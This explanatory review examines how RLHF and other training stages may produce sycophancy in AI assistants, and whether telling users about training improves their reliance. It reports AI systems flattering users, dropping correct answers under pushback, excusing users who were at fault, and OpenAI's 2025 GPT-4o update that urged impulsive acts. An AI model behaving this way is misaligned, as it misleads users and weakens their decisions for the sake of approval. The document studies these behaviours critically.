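# Does explaining how AI assistants are trained help people trust them the right amount?

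## What could users be told about training, and what would better-calibrated trust look like?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that write an answer by repeatedly computing which word is likely to come next. Companies build them in stages. In some stages, people, or AI models standing in for them, compare answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It makes assistants more helpful, but researchers have long suspected that it also causes sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user when the facts or the situation do not justify it.

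Sycophancy can harm users, and many people propose telling them about it as an easy remedy. Someone who knows how companies train assistants might check more, defer less and still accept good answers. Such a notice can only be as accurate as researchers' knowledge of the training, which changed considerably in 2026. The goal is better calibration, which means a closer match between a person's trust or reliance and how dependable the assistant is in each case. A drop in users' trust is therefore not enough to show that the notice worked.

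### From raw text to an assistant

Training starts with a very large body of text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process, called pre-training, is repeated an enormous number of times and produces a base model. The base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably answer people. It may follow a question with more questions.

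Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns the base model into something like an assistant. The model still learns by predicting text, but the text now consists of requests paired with good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of the plainer company descriptions of the process, explains that humans or existing models write these answers.

A rater then compares two or more answers to the same request and picks the best. The raters vary, as Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. For HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the company Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if the request had been their own. On the website Chatbot Arena, ordinary visitors vote between answers that usually come from two different models.

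The next stage needs a verdict on far more answers than people could read, so the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second program that takes a request and an answer and returns a score, r. A common fitting rule, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices like this:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73%. The fitting procedure searches for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

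In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In the idealised case that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores.

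Actual training methods differ from this outline. Many developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. AI judges often replace human raters. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. OpenAI describes combining several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

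### How a preference for agreement becomes sycophancy

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange in which a user asked ChatGPT which country produced the most rice in 2020. ChatGPT correctly answered China. When the user doubted this and asked whether it was sure, ChatGPT apologised and named India.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant fresh from SFT gives way to such an objection 30% of the time and otherwise stands by China. Raters compare the two replies. Because the apology is polite and few raters look up rice statistics, giving way wins 60% of the comparisons. The reward model will then score it about 0.4 points above standing firm, the gap that corresponds to a 60% win rate (ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405). Reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of giving way by 1.5 for each unit of β, so the assistant gives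 way 39% of the time at β = 1, 59% at β = 3 and 76% at β = 5. Optimisation has amplified the raters' mild preference into behaviour none of them asked for. If they had preferred the correct answer by the same margin, the same training at β = 5 would have cut the rate from 30% to about 5%.

Shapira and colleagues prove the general version of this. Training against a reward raises sycophancy on a given request exactly when the agreeing answers, weighted by e^(βr), score higher on average than the correcting ones. If the starting model almost never agrees with the error, training has little sycophancy to amplify. To see how often the condition holds, they added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting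 the top-scoring answer from increasingly large pools made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others.

So the same optimisation can work in either direction, and it favoured correction on most of the prompts in that experiment. The 30–40% figure is not an estimate for ordinary conversations, because the researchers prompted a model to write both kinds of answer. The proof also assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation.

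### Is RLHF the cause?

Sharma and colleagues did much to establish the idea that it is. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all long since superseded. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and they often repeated the user's mistake when the user credited a poem to the wrong poet. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to an error on 98% of questions. To look for a cause, the team had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, then checked which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6%.

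In the same study, however, optimising answers against the reward model behind Claude 2 raised some forms of sycophancy and lowered others. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so the team suspected that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning contributed too.

The best-known case in a product involved GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update to it on Friday 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it explained that the update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.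 OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The small number of users who tried the model before release had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead.

OpenAI's account is the closest thing to direct evidence that training for approval made a deployed assistant more sycophantic. But it is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, several changes were made at once, and OpenAI said only that the cause was "likely". OpenAI also said that one reward signal had been restraining the sycophancy that another encouraged, so a notice telling users simply that reinforcement learning caused the problem would leave out that it had also helped contain it.

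Outsiders usually can't check at which stage sycophancy enters a commercial model, because companies don't release the intermediate versions. A few groups publish everything, and in 2026 several teams used these open models to investigate. The most direct challenge to the view that RLHF causes sycophancy comes from Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They followed three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through every stage and scored them on dropping a right answer under pressure, echoing a user's opinions, and validating users in personal dilemmas. After SFT, before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. SFT also used between 7 and 43 times as many training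 examples as preference training.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite for one of these models, OLMo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, they asked it factual questions that it could answer and then objected to its answers. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. Yang and colleagues used different questions and a series of escalating rebuttals, and their rate rose only from 60.5% after SFT to 63.8% after DPO.

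Human raters rewarding flattery cannot explain even the jump to 32%, because AI models wrote the answers and no person chose between most of them. In about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the winning answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the losing answer. The large model happened to be 22.5 times as sycophantic as the tiny one, and DPO passed that difference on to the model being trained. The pairs looked harmless, because when just one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer won only 10.6% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the winners and losers and retrained, the rate of giving way dropped to 0.6%. In Tülu 3, where an AI judge had picked the winners from a wide pool of models, preference training lowered the rate slightly.

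Some of the contradictions may come from using "sycophancy" for two different behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. The first behaviour is leaning towards a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Pre-training alone produces this in base models, which lean further if the claim comes from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. The second is abandoning an answer because the user objects. The base models that the team could measure mostly kept their answers, while every later version gave them up more often, starting with supervised fine-tuning. If the user's reply named a wrong alternative, the later versions adopted it on 61–100% of the questions whose answers they had known, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came with the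 question.

Yao and colleagues' findings leave some questions open. Yang and colleagues found high rates of dropped answers in base models too, perhaps because base models are not built for conversation and each team has to find its own way to get replies from them.

Human raters seem to favour agreement less strongly than the simple story requires. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta graded tens of thousands of comparisons for how far each answer validated the user. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more validating one 35.5% of the time and the less validating one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of this preference for validation arose where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right. But when users made unsound moral or interpersonal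 claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured validation by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it.

The same team traced agreement to two further sources. AI judges instructed to reward qualities such as supportiveness made a small model somewhat more sycophantic than judges given the opposite instructions. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, which involves no training, also raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

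The studies of open models are strong evidence against RLHF as the sole source of sycophancy, but weaker evidence against the broader idea that approval matters in commercial assistants. The models that Yang and colleagues traced have at most 8 billion parameters, and all three recipes use DPO or a close relative instead of a reward model fitted to human choices. Many of their SFT examples also came from commercial models that had already gone through preference training. Approval may therefore have influenced the open models through those examples, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether it did.

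### What a notice could truthfully contain

On this evidence, a company could justifiably tell users, "We trained this assistant partly on judgements about which answers are better, and it sometimes agrees with users who are wrong." The evidence doesn't support saying "It agrees with you because people rewarded flattery", at least as a general truth about assistants. Even the milder claim that the assistant behaves as if it sought approval is open to dispute, since *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that a model's default internal activity looks more like conflict avoidance.

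One standard text for all products would also misdescribe many of them. When the prompt included no user profile, the 14 models Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately at rates between 0.18% and 47.88%. The test set was designed to provoke sycophancy, so everyday rates will differ, but a warning suited to the models with the highest rates would mislead users of those with the lowest.

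The word "sycophancy" is also unclear, because experts disagree about which behaviours it covers. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. Most recognised open flattery as sycophantic, but they disagreed about softened feedback and a reassuring tone. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark that measures giving in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on one that measures validation in personal advice. Telling users that an assistant "may be sycophantic" therefore doesn't tell them which of these behaviours to watch for.

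Experiments on informing users have tested several quite different messages, and a result for one does not carry over to another.

| Kind of disclosure | What the user learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | Only that they are talking to an AI | "This chatbot is AI" |
| Mechanism explanation | How developers train a language model and how it produces text | A short lesson on next-word prediction |
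| Aim disclosure | What the assistant or adviser has instructions, an inclination or a payment to promote | A notice that the chatbot's purpose is to persuade |
| Sycophancy warning | That the assistant may agree with users who are wrong | "may agree with you and validate you even when you are wrong" |

The two quoted labels come from an experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Telling people that they are talking to an AI usually adds very little to what they know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared this kind of label with a disclosure of persuasive intent and found that 98–99% of participants knew they had talked to a chatbot, including those who saw no label.

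An explanation of RLHF fits more than one row. It describes a mechanism, and because it names what the training rewards, it also comes close to an aim disclosure. If it ends with "so the assistant may agree with you when you are wrong", it includes a sycophancy warning too. No experiment appears to have tested such an explanation on its own, so the evidence on whether it would help is indirect and comes from studies of its parts and of similar explanations.

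### Blanket doubt and selective doubt

Trust is what a person believes or reports about how dependable an assistant is. Reliance is whether the person accepts, checks or rejects its output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that the two do not always match. A person in a hurry may accept an answer from an assistant they do not much trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of recent research on AI-assisted decisions, also treats trust, reliance and appropriate reliance as separate things to measure. A questionnaire showing that trust fell after a notice is therefore weak evidence that anyone decided differently.

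Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. Discrimination is how much more often a person accepts correct outputs than wrong ones.

An invented example shows why all of these matter. An assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. Whenever the user rejects an answer, they solve the problem alone and get it right half the time. A user who has heard nothing about sycophancy accepts 72 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. They reject the remaining 14 answers and solve 7 of those problems correctly, which brings the total to 79 correct. If the user then reads a notice, they could react in one of two ways.

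| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Discrimination | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told nothing | 72 (90%) | 14 (70%) | 20 points | 79 |
| Blanket doubt | 60 (75%) | 11 (55%) | 20 points | 74.5 |
| Selective doubt | 72 (90%) | 6 (30%) | 60 points | 83 |

Over-reliance falls in both cases, from 14 wrong answers accepted to 11 with blanket doubt and 6 with selective doubt, but only selective doubt improves calibration. A study that counted only accepted errors would make both notices look successful, even though the user with blanket doubt ends up with fewer correct answers than before. Their 15 extra rejections include 12 right answers and 3 wrong ones, the same four-to-one mix as in the assistant's output as a whole, so they do no better than rejecting answers at random. Their under-reliance rises from 8 cases to 20, and their discrimination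 does not change.

If the user accepts R right and W wrong answers, the expected number correct is 50 + (R − W)/2. Rejecting a right answer therefore lowers the expected number by half a point, and rejecting a wrong one raises it by the same amount. Accepting every answer would give 80, one more than the uninformed user gets. With an assistant this good and a user this unsure, doubt helps only if it leads the user to reject more wrong answers than right ones. If the assistant were right less often than the user working alone, even indiscriminate doubt would help.

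*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalizes this separation. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and it separates the loss caused by following recommendations too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to distinguish good recommendations from bad ones.

Measuring discrimination in real people takes some care. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explainable AI, points out that a person who ends up with the AI's correct answer may have judged the advice well or may have already held that view. One remedy is to record each person's own answer before showing them the advice. Researchers can then count how many people who started out wrong switched after receiving correct advice (relative AI reliance), and how many who started out right kept their answer after receiving wrong advice (relative self-reliance).

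Neither ratio captures sycophancy toward a user's mistake, because both leave out cases in which the user's initial answer and the assistant's advice are wrong. Sycophancy also breaks an assumption in the invented example. A user who rejects an ordinary error might well find the right answer half the time. But when the assistant has repeated the user's own error, rejecting it means giving up a belief they already hold, with nothing in the conversation to replace it, so they are probably less likely to find the right answer alone. Experiments on disclosure therefore need cases in which the assistant agrees with a user who is wrong and cases in which it agrees with a user who is right, so that researchers can distinguish skill at spotting bad advice from general suspicion.

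### Advice without an answer key

All of this scoring requires someone to know which answers are right, as they can for a question about rice production. But a question like "Was I wrong to skip my sister's wedding?" may have no agreed answer. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that over-reliance is harder to detect in such areas and may have greater consequences.

Researchers have found indirect ways to measure the assistant's side. The ELEPHANT benchmark, which Yang and colleagues used for personal dilemmas, compares a model's replies with replies from a crowd of people. It also uses posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and the community votes on who was at fault. A reply counts as sycophantic if it absolves a poster whom the community blamed, though the community has heard only one side and a majority can be wrong. A better test in the same benchmark retells a conflict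 from the other party's point of view. An assistant that clears both parties has contradicted itself, no matter who was at fault. Ye and colleagues describe another approach, which measures whether a model moves further towards the user's position than a perfectly rational reasoner would on the same evidence. This approach requires someone to decide what the rational reasoner would have believed at the start.

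None of these substitutes can be used to score the user. Experimenters studying personal advice can instead measure influence, meaning the change that an assistant causes in a person's beliefs, intentions or decisions. In the warning-label experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants who had discussed a real conflict how far they felt in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. If a notice made such participants feel less in the right on average, that would be an improvement for those who had behaved badly. But those who had been wronged would be doubting an assistant that had told them the truth. The average can't separate the two groups because nobody has recorded which participants were in the wrong.

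## How do agreeable assistants affect people who are told nothing?

A notice about sycophancy is useful only if agreeable assistants mislead people who have not read one. Recent experiments on this have had mixed results. Chatbots that took the user's side in personal conflicts made people more certain they were right and less willing to make amends. But in a set of 30 decision tasks, a chatbot that favoured the user's side still moved people away from their initial leanings, and it made their answers more accurate on tasks that had a right answer. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments used different tasks and compared agreeable chatbots with different alternatives.

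### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On everyday requests for advice, human advisers approved in 39% of cases and the models in about 87%. The paper's headline figure, that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is the gap in percentage points; the models approved more than twice as often. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum that the ELEPHANT benchmark uses, all from people the community had voted to blame. The models judged the poster not to be at fault in 51% of them.

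The comparison with human advisers leaves out most of the models' replies because they took no clear side. The typical model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also reports results with every reply counted, and in those, two of the 11 models explicitly approved less often than people did. The tests date from March to August 2025 and covered models that have since been replaced, such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

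Cheng and colleagues tested how this approval affects people in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either approved of the poster's behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

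| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The numbers are differences in points between people who received approval and people who received criticism. The effects were smallest, but still present, when people talked about their own lives. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

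People also preferred the approving replies. In the live chat, they rated the approving chatbot about 8% higher for capability, 9% higher for integrity, and 13% higher as something they would use again. If companies train on ratings like these, they risk rewarding the behaviour that made people less willing to apologise.

The second experiment also tested the effect of AI disclosure. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although AI had produced all the replies. Participants trusted the adviser less when they were told it was an AI, rating its integrity, for example, 1.09 points lower. But approving replies still made them feel more in the right and less willing to make amends, about as much as they did for participants who believed they were reading a person's advice. The label did not, however, include any warning that the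 AI might be taking their side.

### What the quarrel experiments compared

The live chat compared an agreeable chatbot with a disapproving one, not with a balanced one. According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the team instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The one-point gap could therefore come from approval making people surer of themselves, disapproval making them less sure, or both. The researchers had also selected conflicts in which either side might have a reasonable case, so some participants were probably in the right, and for them the disapproving chatbot was misleading.

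The agreeable version was realistic for its time. When the team gave the same conversations to the standard GPT-4o and GPT-5, these models approved of users' actions about as often as the agreeable version did, and far more often than the critical one. The experiment had no neutral condition. The team had considered one, but found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

### Three weeks of agreement

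Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot. GPT-4o wrote a reply without any instruction to take a side, and a second pass removed any remaining validating language. The largest of their five studies randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable chatbot, the neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The topics involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where easy approval could do harm.

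Compared with the neutral group, people who used the agreeable chatbot came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring it over friends and family for advice. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70). Both effects are small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. The agreeable chatbot did not reduce the time people spent with others or make them more certain of their views, and it had no detectable effect on their intellectual humility or on how they rated themselves against the average person.

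In a further study of 1,099 people, those who had one conversation about a conflict with an agreeable chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used a neutral one, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Criticism may therefore have produced much of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found in their experiments about quarrels. The evidence does not settle this, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, and a neutral reply can itself come across as approval.

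Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three chatbot styles, without labels, and pick the one they most wanted to keep talking to. They picked the agreeable chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to report that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and those who picked the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity. Many people, then, chose the agreeable chatbot because they liked talking to it, and a notice about the quality of its advice would not address that reason.

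The chatbots in the three-week study kept no memory between conversations, but many commercial assistants now do. Jain and colleagues (2025) report in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that a stored user profile raised one measure of agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Long-term effects could therefore be larger in products with memory, although the three-week study did not test any.

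### Thirty decisions and a group without AI

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) designed the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* to test whether people would have decided better without the assistant, which none of these comparisons shows. They recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30 that other researchers had assembled. The set included dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments, estimating a tax bill and judging a public policy. After reading a task, participants indicated which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone or first spent a few minutes chatting with one of two chatbots. The baseline chatbot imitated a consumer product. The other had an extra instruction to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

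The baseline chatbot was clearly sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it agreed more than it disagreed in all 30 tasks. Yet people leaning in opposite directions ended up closer together, when they should have ended up further apart if they had taken this at face value. Without a chat, the two groups' final choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations on average, and the baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. The estimate pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and moral tasks did not differ significantly from the rest. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen.

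Moving away from a first leaning is not always an improvement. For example, someone who meant to give generously to a stranger and then gave less has not corrected a mistake. The stronger evidence comes from tasks with a correct answer, where the baseline chatbot modestly improved accuracy, by 0.12 standard deviations compared with having no AI, even though it was measurably biased in the user's favour.

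Sycophancy still had a downside. The extra instruction raised the supportive share of the chatbot's considerations to 77% and removed most of the convergence that the baseline chatbot had produced, leaving a statistically insignificant 0.03 standard deviations. Participants did not end up more extreme than people who had decided alone, but they found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the baseline.

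Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the tasks' opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading products in September 2026. Every model favoured the user's leaning, on average about as much as the baseline chatbot did, and none did so as strongly as the version with the extra instruction. They found no upward trend since 2024. For decisions of this kind, the baseline results are therefore a better guide to current products than the results with the extra instruction.

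### When an ordinary chatbot hides the answer

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) found that an assistant can keep people from finding the truth without special instructions to do so. The researchers told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and had a chatbot supply further examples. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Most people start with a narrower guess, such as "each number goes up by two", and 8, 10, 12 fits both rules. People can discover their mistake only from an example such as 2, 8, 14, which fits the hidden rule but not their guess.

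After three rounds, 5.9% of participants using an unmodified GPT-5.1 had found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those whose chatbot drew on a fixed list of random even numbers. Participants using the unmodified model still became more confident, and their results resembled those of participants using a chatbot that the researchers had told to confirm each guess.

In this task, participants saw only the evidence the assistant gave them and could not test sequences of their own, so when its examples fitted a wrong guess, they could not discover the error. In most of the 30 decision tasks, by contrast, even a biased chatbot raised some opposing arguments and useful facts. The more opposing arguments it gave, the more people's choices converged. The rule experiment had no group working without a chatbot, so it shows how much better the examples could have been, but not whether the assistant left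 anyone worse off than working alone.

### Accuracy without approval

The preference for agreeable assistants also appears in more ordinary tasks. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with four personalities. A standard version received no special instruction, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and an "objective" one was told to judge claims on their merits and change its answer only if the user gave a good reason. All four did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the standard version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

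Participants then used the four versions without knowing which they had. In a study of 200 people who discussed policies such as a four-day working week, participants rated their trust in the objective version at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the standard one. They also found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the standard one. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the standard model on any of these measures, which fits the finding that people had little desire for more flattery than ordinary products already provide.

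Participants trusted the objective version less even though it was more dependable under pressure, which is the reverse of good calibration. These ratings do not prove that people prefer wrong answers, because the participants were discussing opinions and never saw the factual questions on which the objective version did well. Its instructions also affected its tone, so they may have disliked how it disagreed more than the fact that it did. Still, companies or users who judge assistants by trust ratings alone may pick the wrong one.

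The choice of assistant had less effect on people's final opinions and writing. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the standard one, but the overall test fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. In a separate study, 198 people revised two emails with the assistant's feedback, and the quality of the final drafts did not differ detectably between versions. Both studies had only about 50 people per version, so they could have missed modest effects.

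### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | Agreeable chatbot compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | A real personal conflict | A disapproving chatbot | People felt more in the right and less willing to make amends |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Personal advice | A neutral chatbot | Small shift towards AI for advice, lower social satisfaction, no rise in certainty |
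| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decision tasks | No chatbot | Choices moved away from first leanings and accuracy rose |
| Batista and Griffiths | Finding a hidden rule | A chatbot giving random examples | Far fewer people found the rule |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy discussions and emails | An "objective" chatbot | Higher ratings, no detectable difference in opinion change or writing quality |

The comparison group matters most. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only their two chatbots, leaving out the people who decided alone, they would naturally have concluded that sycophancy entrenches people's views, because the more sycophantic chatbot left opposing groups about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the baseline chatbot did. That conclusion is correct for that comparison, and it agrees with the experiments on personal conflicts. More sycophancy makes advice worse, but the worse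 advice can still be better than none.

An assistant's effect on people also depends on how strongly it is prompted to agree or disagree. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on four political topics with 3,285 people. As Conlon and Schwardmann read the results, standard models did not change attitudes, but models explicitly instructed to validate or oppose the user sometimes did. A study of an exaggerated chatbot can show that sycophancy can influence people, but it is weaker evidence of how much ordinary assistants do so.

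The experiments also differ in their tasks and outcomes. Few people are personally invested in a tax estimate, and a chatbot can settle it with a fact. In a quarrel, people want to think well of themselves, and the missing information is often the other person's side of the story, which the agreeable chatbot in the live chat mentioned in fewer than 10% of its replies. The decision experiment recorded choices, most with real money at stake, while the experiments on quarrels recorded feelings and intentions, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm in areas closer to people's identity.

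### What general distrust would cost

A notice saying that the baseline chatbot was sycophantic would have been true, but if it had persuaded everyone in the decision experiment to ignore the chatbot, it would have left them worse off. They would have performed like the group without a chatbot, losing the 0.12 standard deviations of accuracy they had gained from the chat in tasks with a correct answer. This is the same blanket doubt as in the earlier invented example, but about a real assistant whose advice was good on average.

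The same notice might help someone whose chatbot has just approved of their behaviour in a quarrel, if they were at fault. In the number task, it could prevent false confidence but would not supply the example that reveals the rule. One person may use the same assistant for all of these purposes, so a general warning applies to its good advice as well as its bad. The warning may even apply mostly to good advice, since people in the decision experiment asked for the chatbot more often in tasks with a correct answer than in moral ones.

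Some users may also be allowing for sycophancy already. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who know how chatbots behave expect some bias in their favour and discount it, which would explain how biased advice could still inform them. They found supporting evidence that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than those who used it less. This is a correlation, and frequent users may differ in other ways. If the explanation is right, a warning would help inexperienced users most, and experienced users who heeded it could discount the same bias twice.

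## Does explaining how a language model works make people rely on it more selectively?

If frequent users learn from experience to discount an assistant's agreement, explaining its training might teach newcomers to do the same faster. A direct test would give two groups the same account of how language models work, but tell only one group that human ratings shaped the answers. Both groups would then use an assistant that is sometimes wrong. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison for RLHF or any other training incentive.

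The experiments closest to this question taught people about language models through a role-playing game, a short text, a five-minute video or a two-hour workshop, and then recorded how they used a chatbot's output. Only the game covered RLHF, and it covered many other topics too. The results are mixed. They suggest that people gain more from a lesson when it gives them something specific to look for or do, but no experiment has compared such a lesson with one that only explains how the models work.

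### A game with RLHF in it

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMimic, a 15-minute tutorial in which people play a language model in training. In the pre-training stage, they choose the next word of a sentence from several options, each with a probability. In the fine-tuning stage, they copy the pattern of example answers, even when an example is misleading. One example suggests that New York was once considered the US capital, and the game then rewards players for naming New York, not Washington, as the capital. Players can see from this how a model learns a falsehood from its training data.

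In the RLHF stage, players see how a reward model ranks two answers and pick the higher-ranked one. One task shows a model learning to refuse a harmful request. The other two show that training on human preferences can favour answers that are persuasive or tailored to the individual. Players therefore learn that a model learns whatever wins approval, which is close to the usual explanation of sycophancy. But none of the tutorial's nine tasks covers an assistant that agrees with a mistaken user.

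The team randomly assigned 274 American adults to play the game or to watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots, in a task that used imaginary money. One chatbot asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, one tried to extract money for no particular cause, and one helped with a hotel booking while promoting certain hotels as "Featured".

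| What the chatbot wanted | Gave in after the history video | Gave in after the game |
|---|---|---|
| A charity donation | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money for no stated cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| A booking at a featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three combined | 59.4% | 48.2% |

After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, the players' odds of giving in were 42% lower (p = .045). This is thin evidence, because the effect was not significant for any of the three chatbots separately, and in another analysis in the same paper the overall effect narrowly missed significance (p = .053).

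People who gave in were also not necessarily making a mistake. Many people would be glad to have donated to a children's charity, and the featured hotels had similar ratings to the others and cost only a few dollars more per night. The game reduced the share of people who gave to the charity by about as much as it reduced the share who paid the manipulative chatbot. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may have made people more resistant to persuasion in general, including persuasion that would benefit them.

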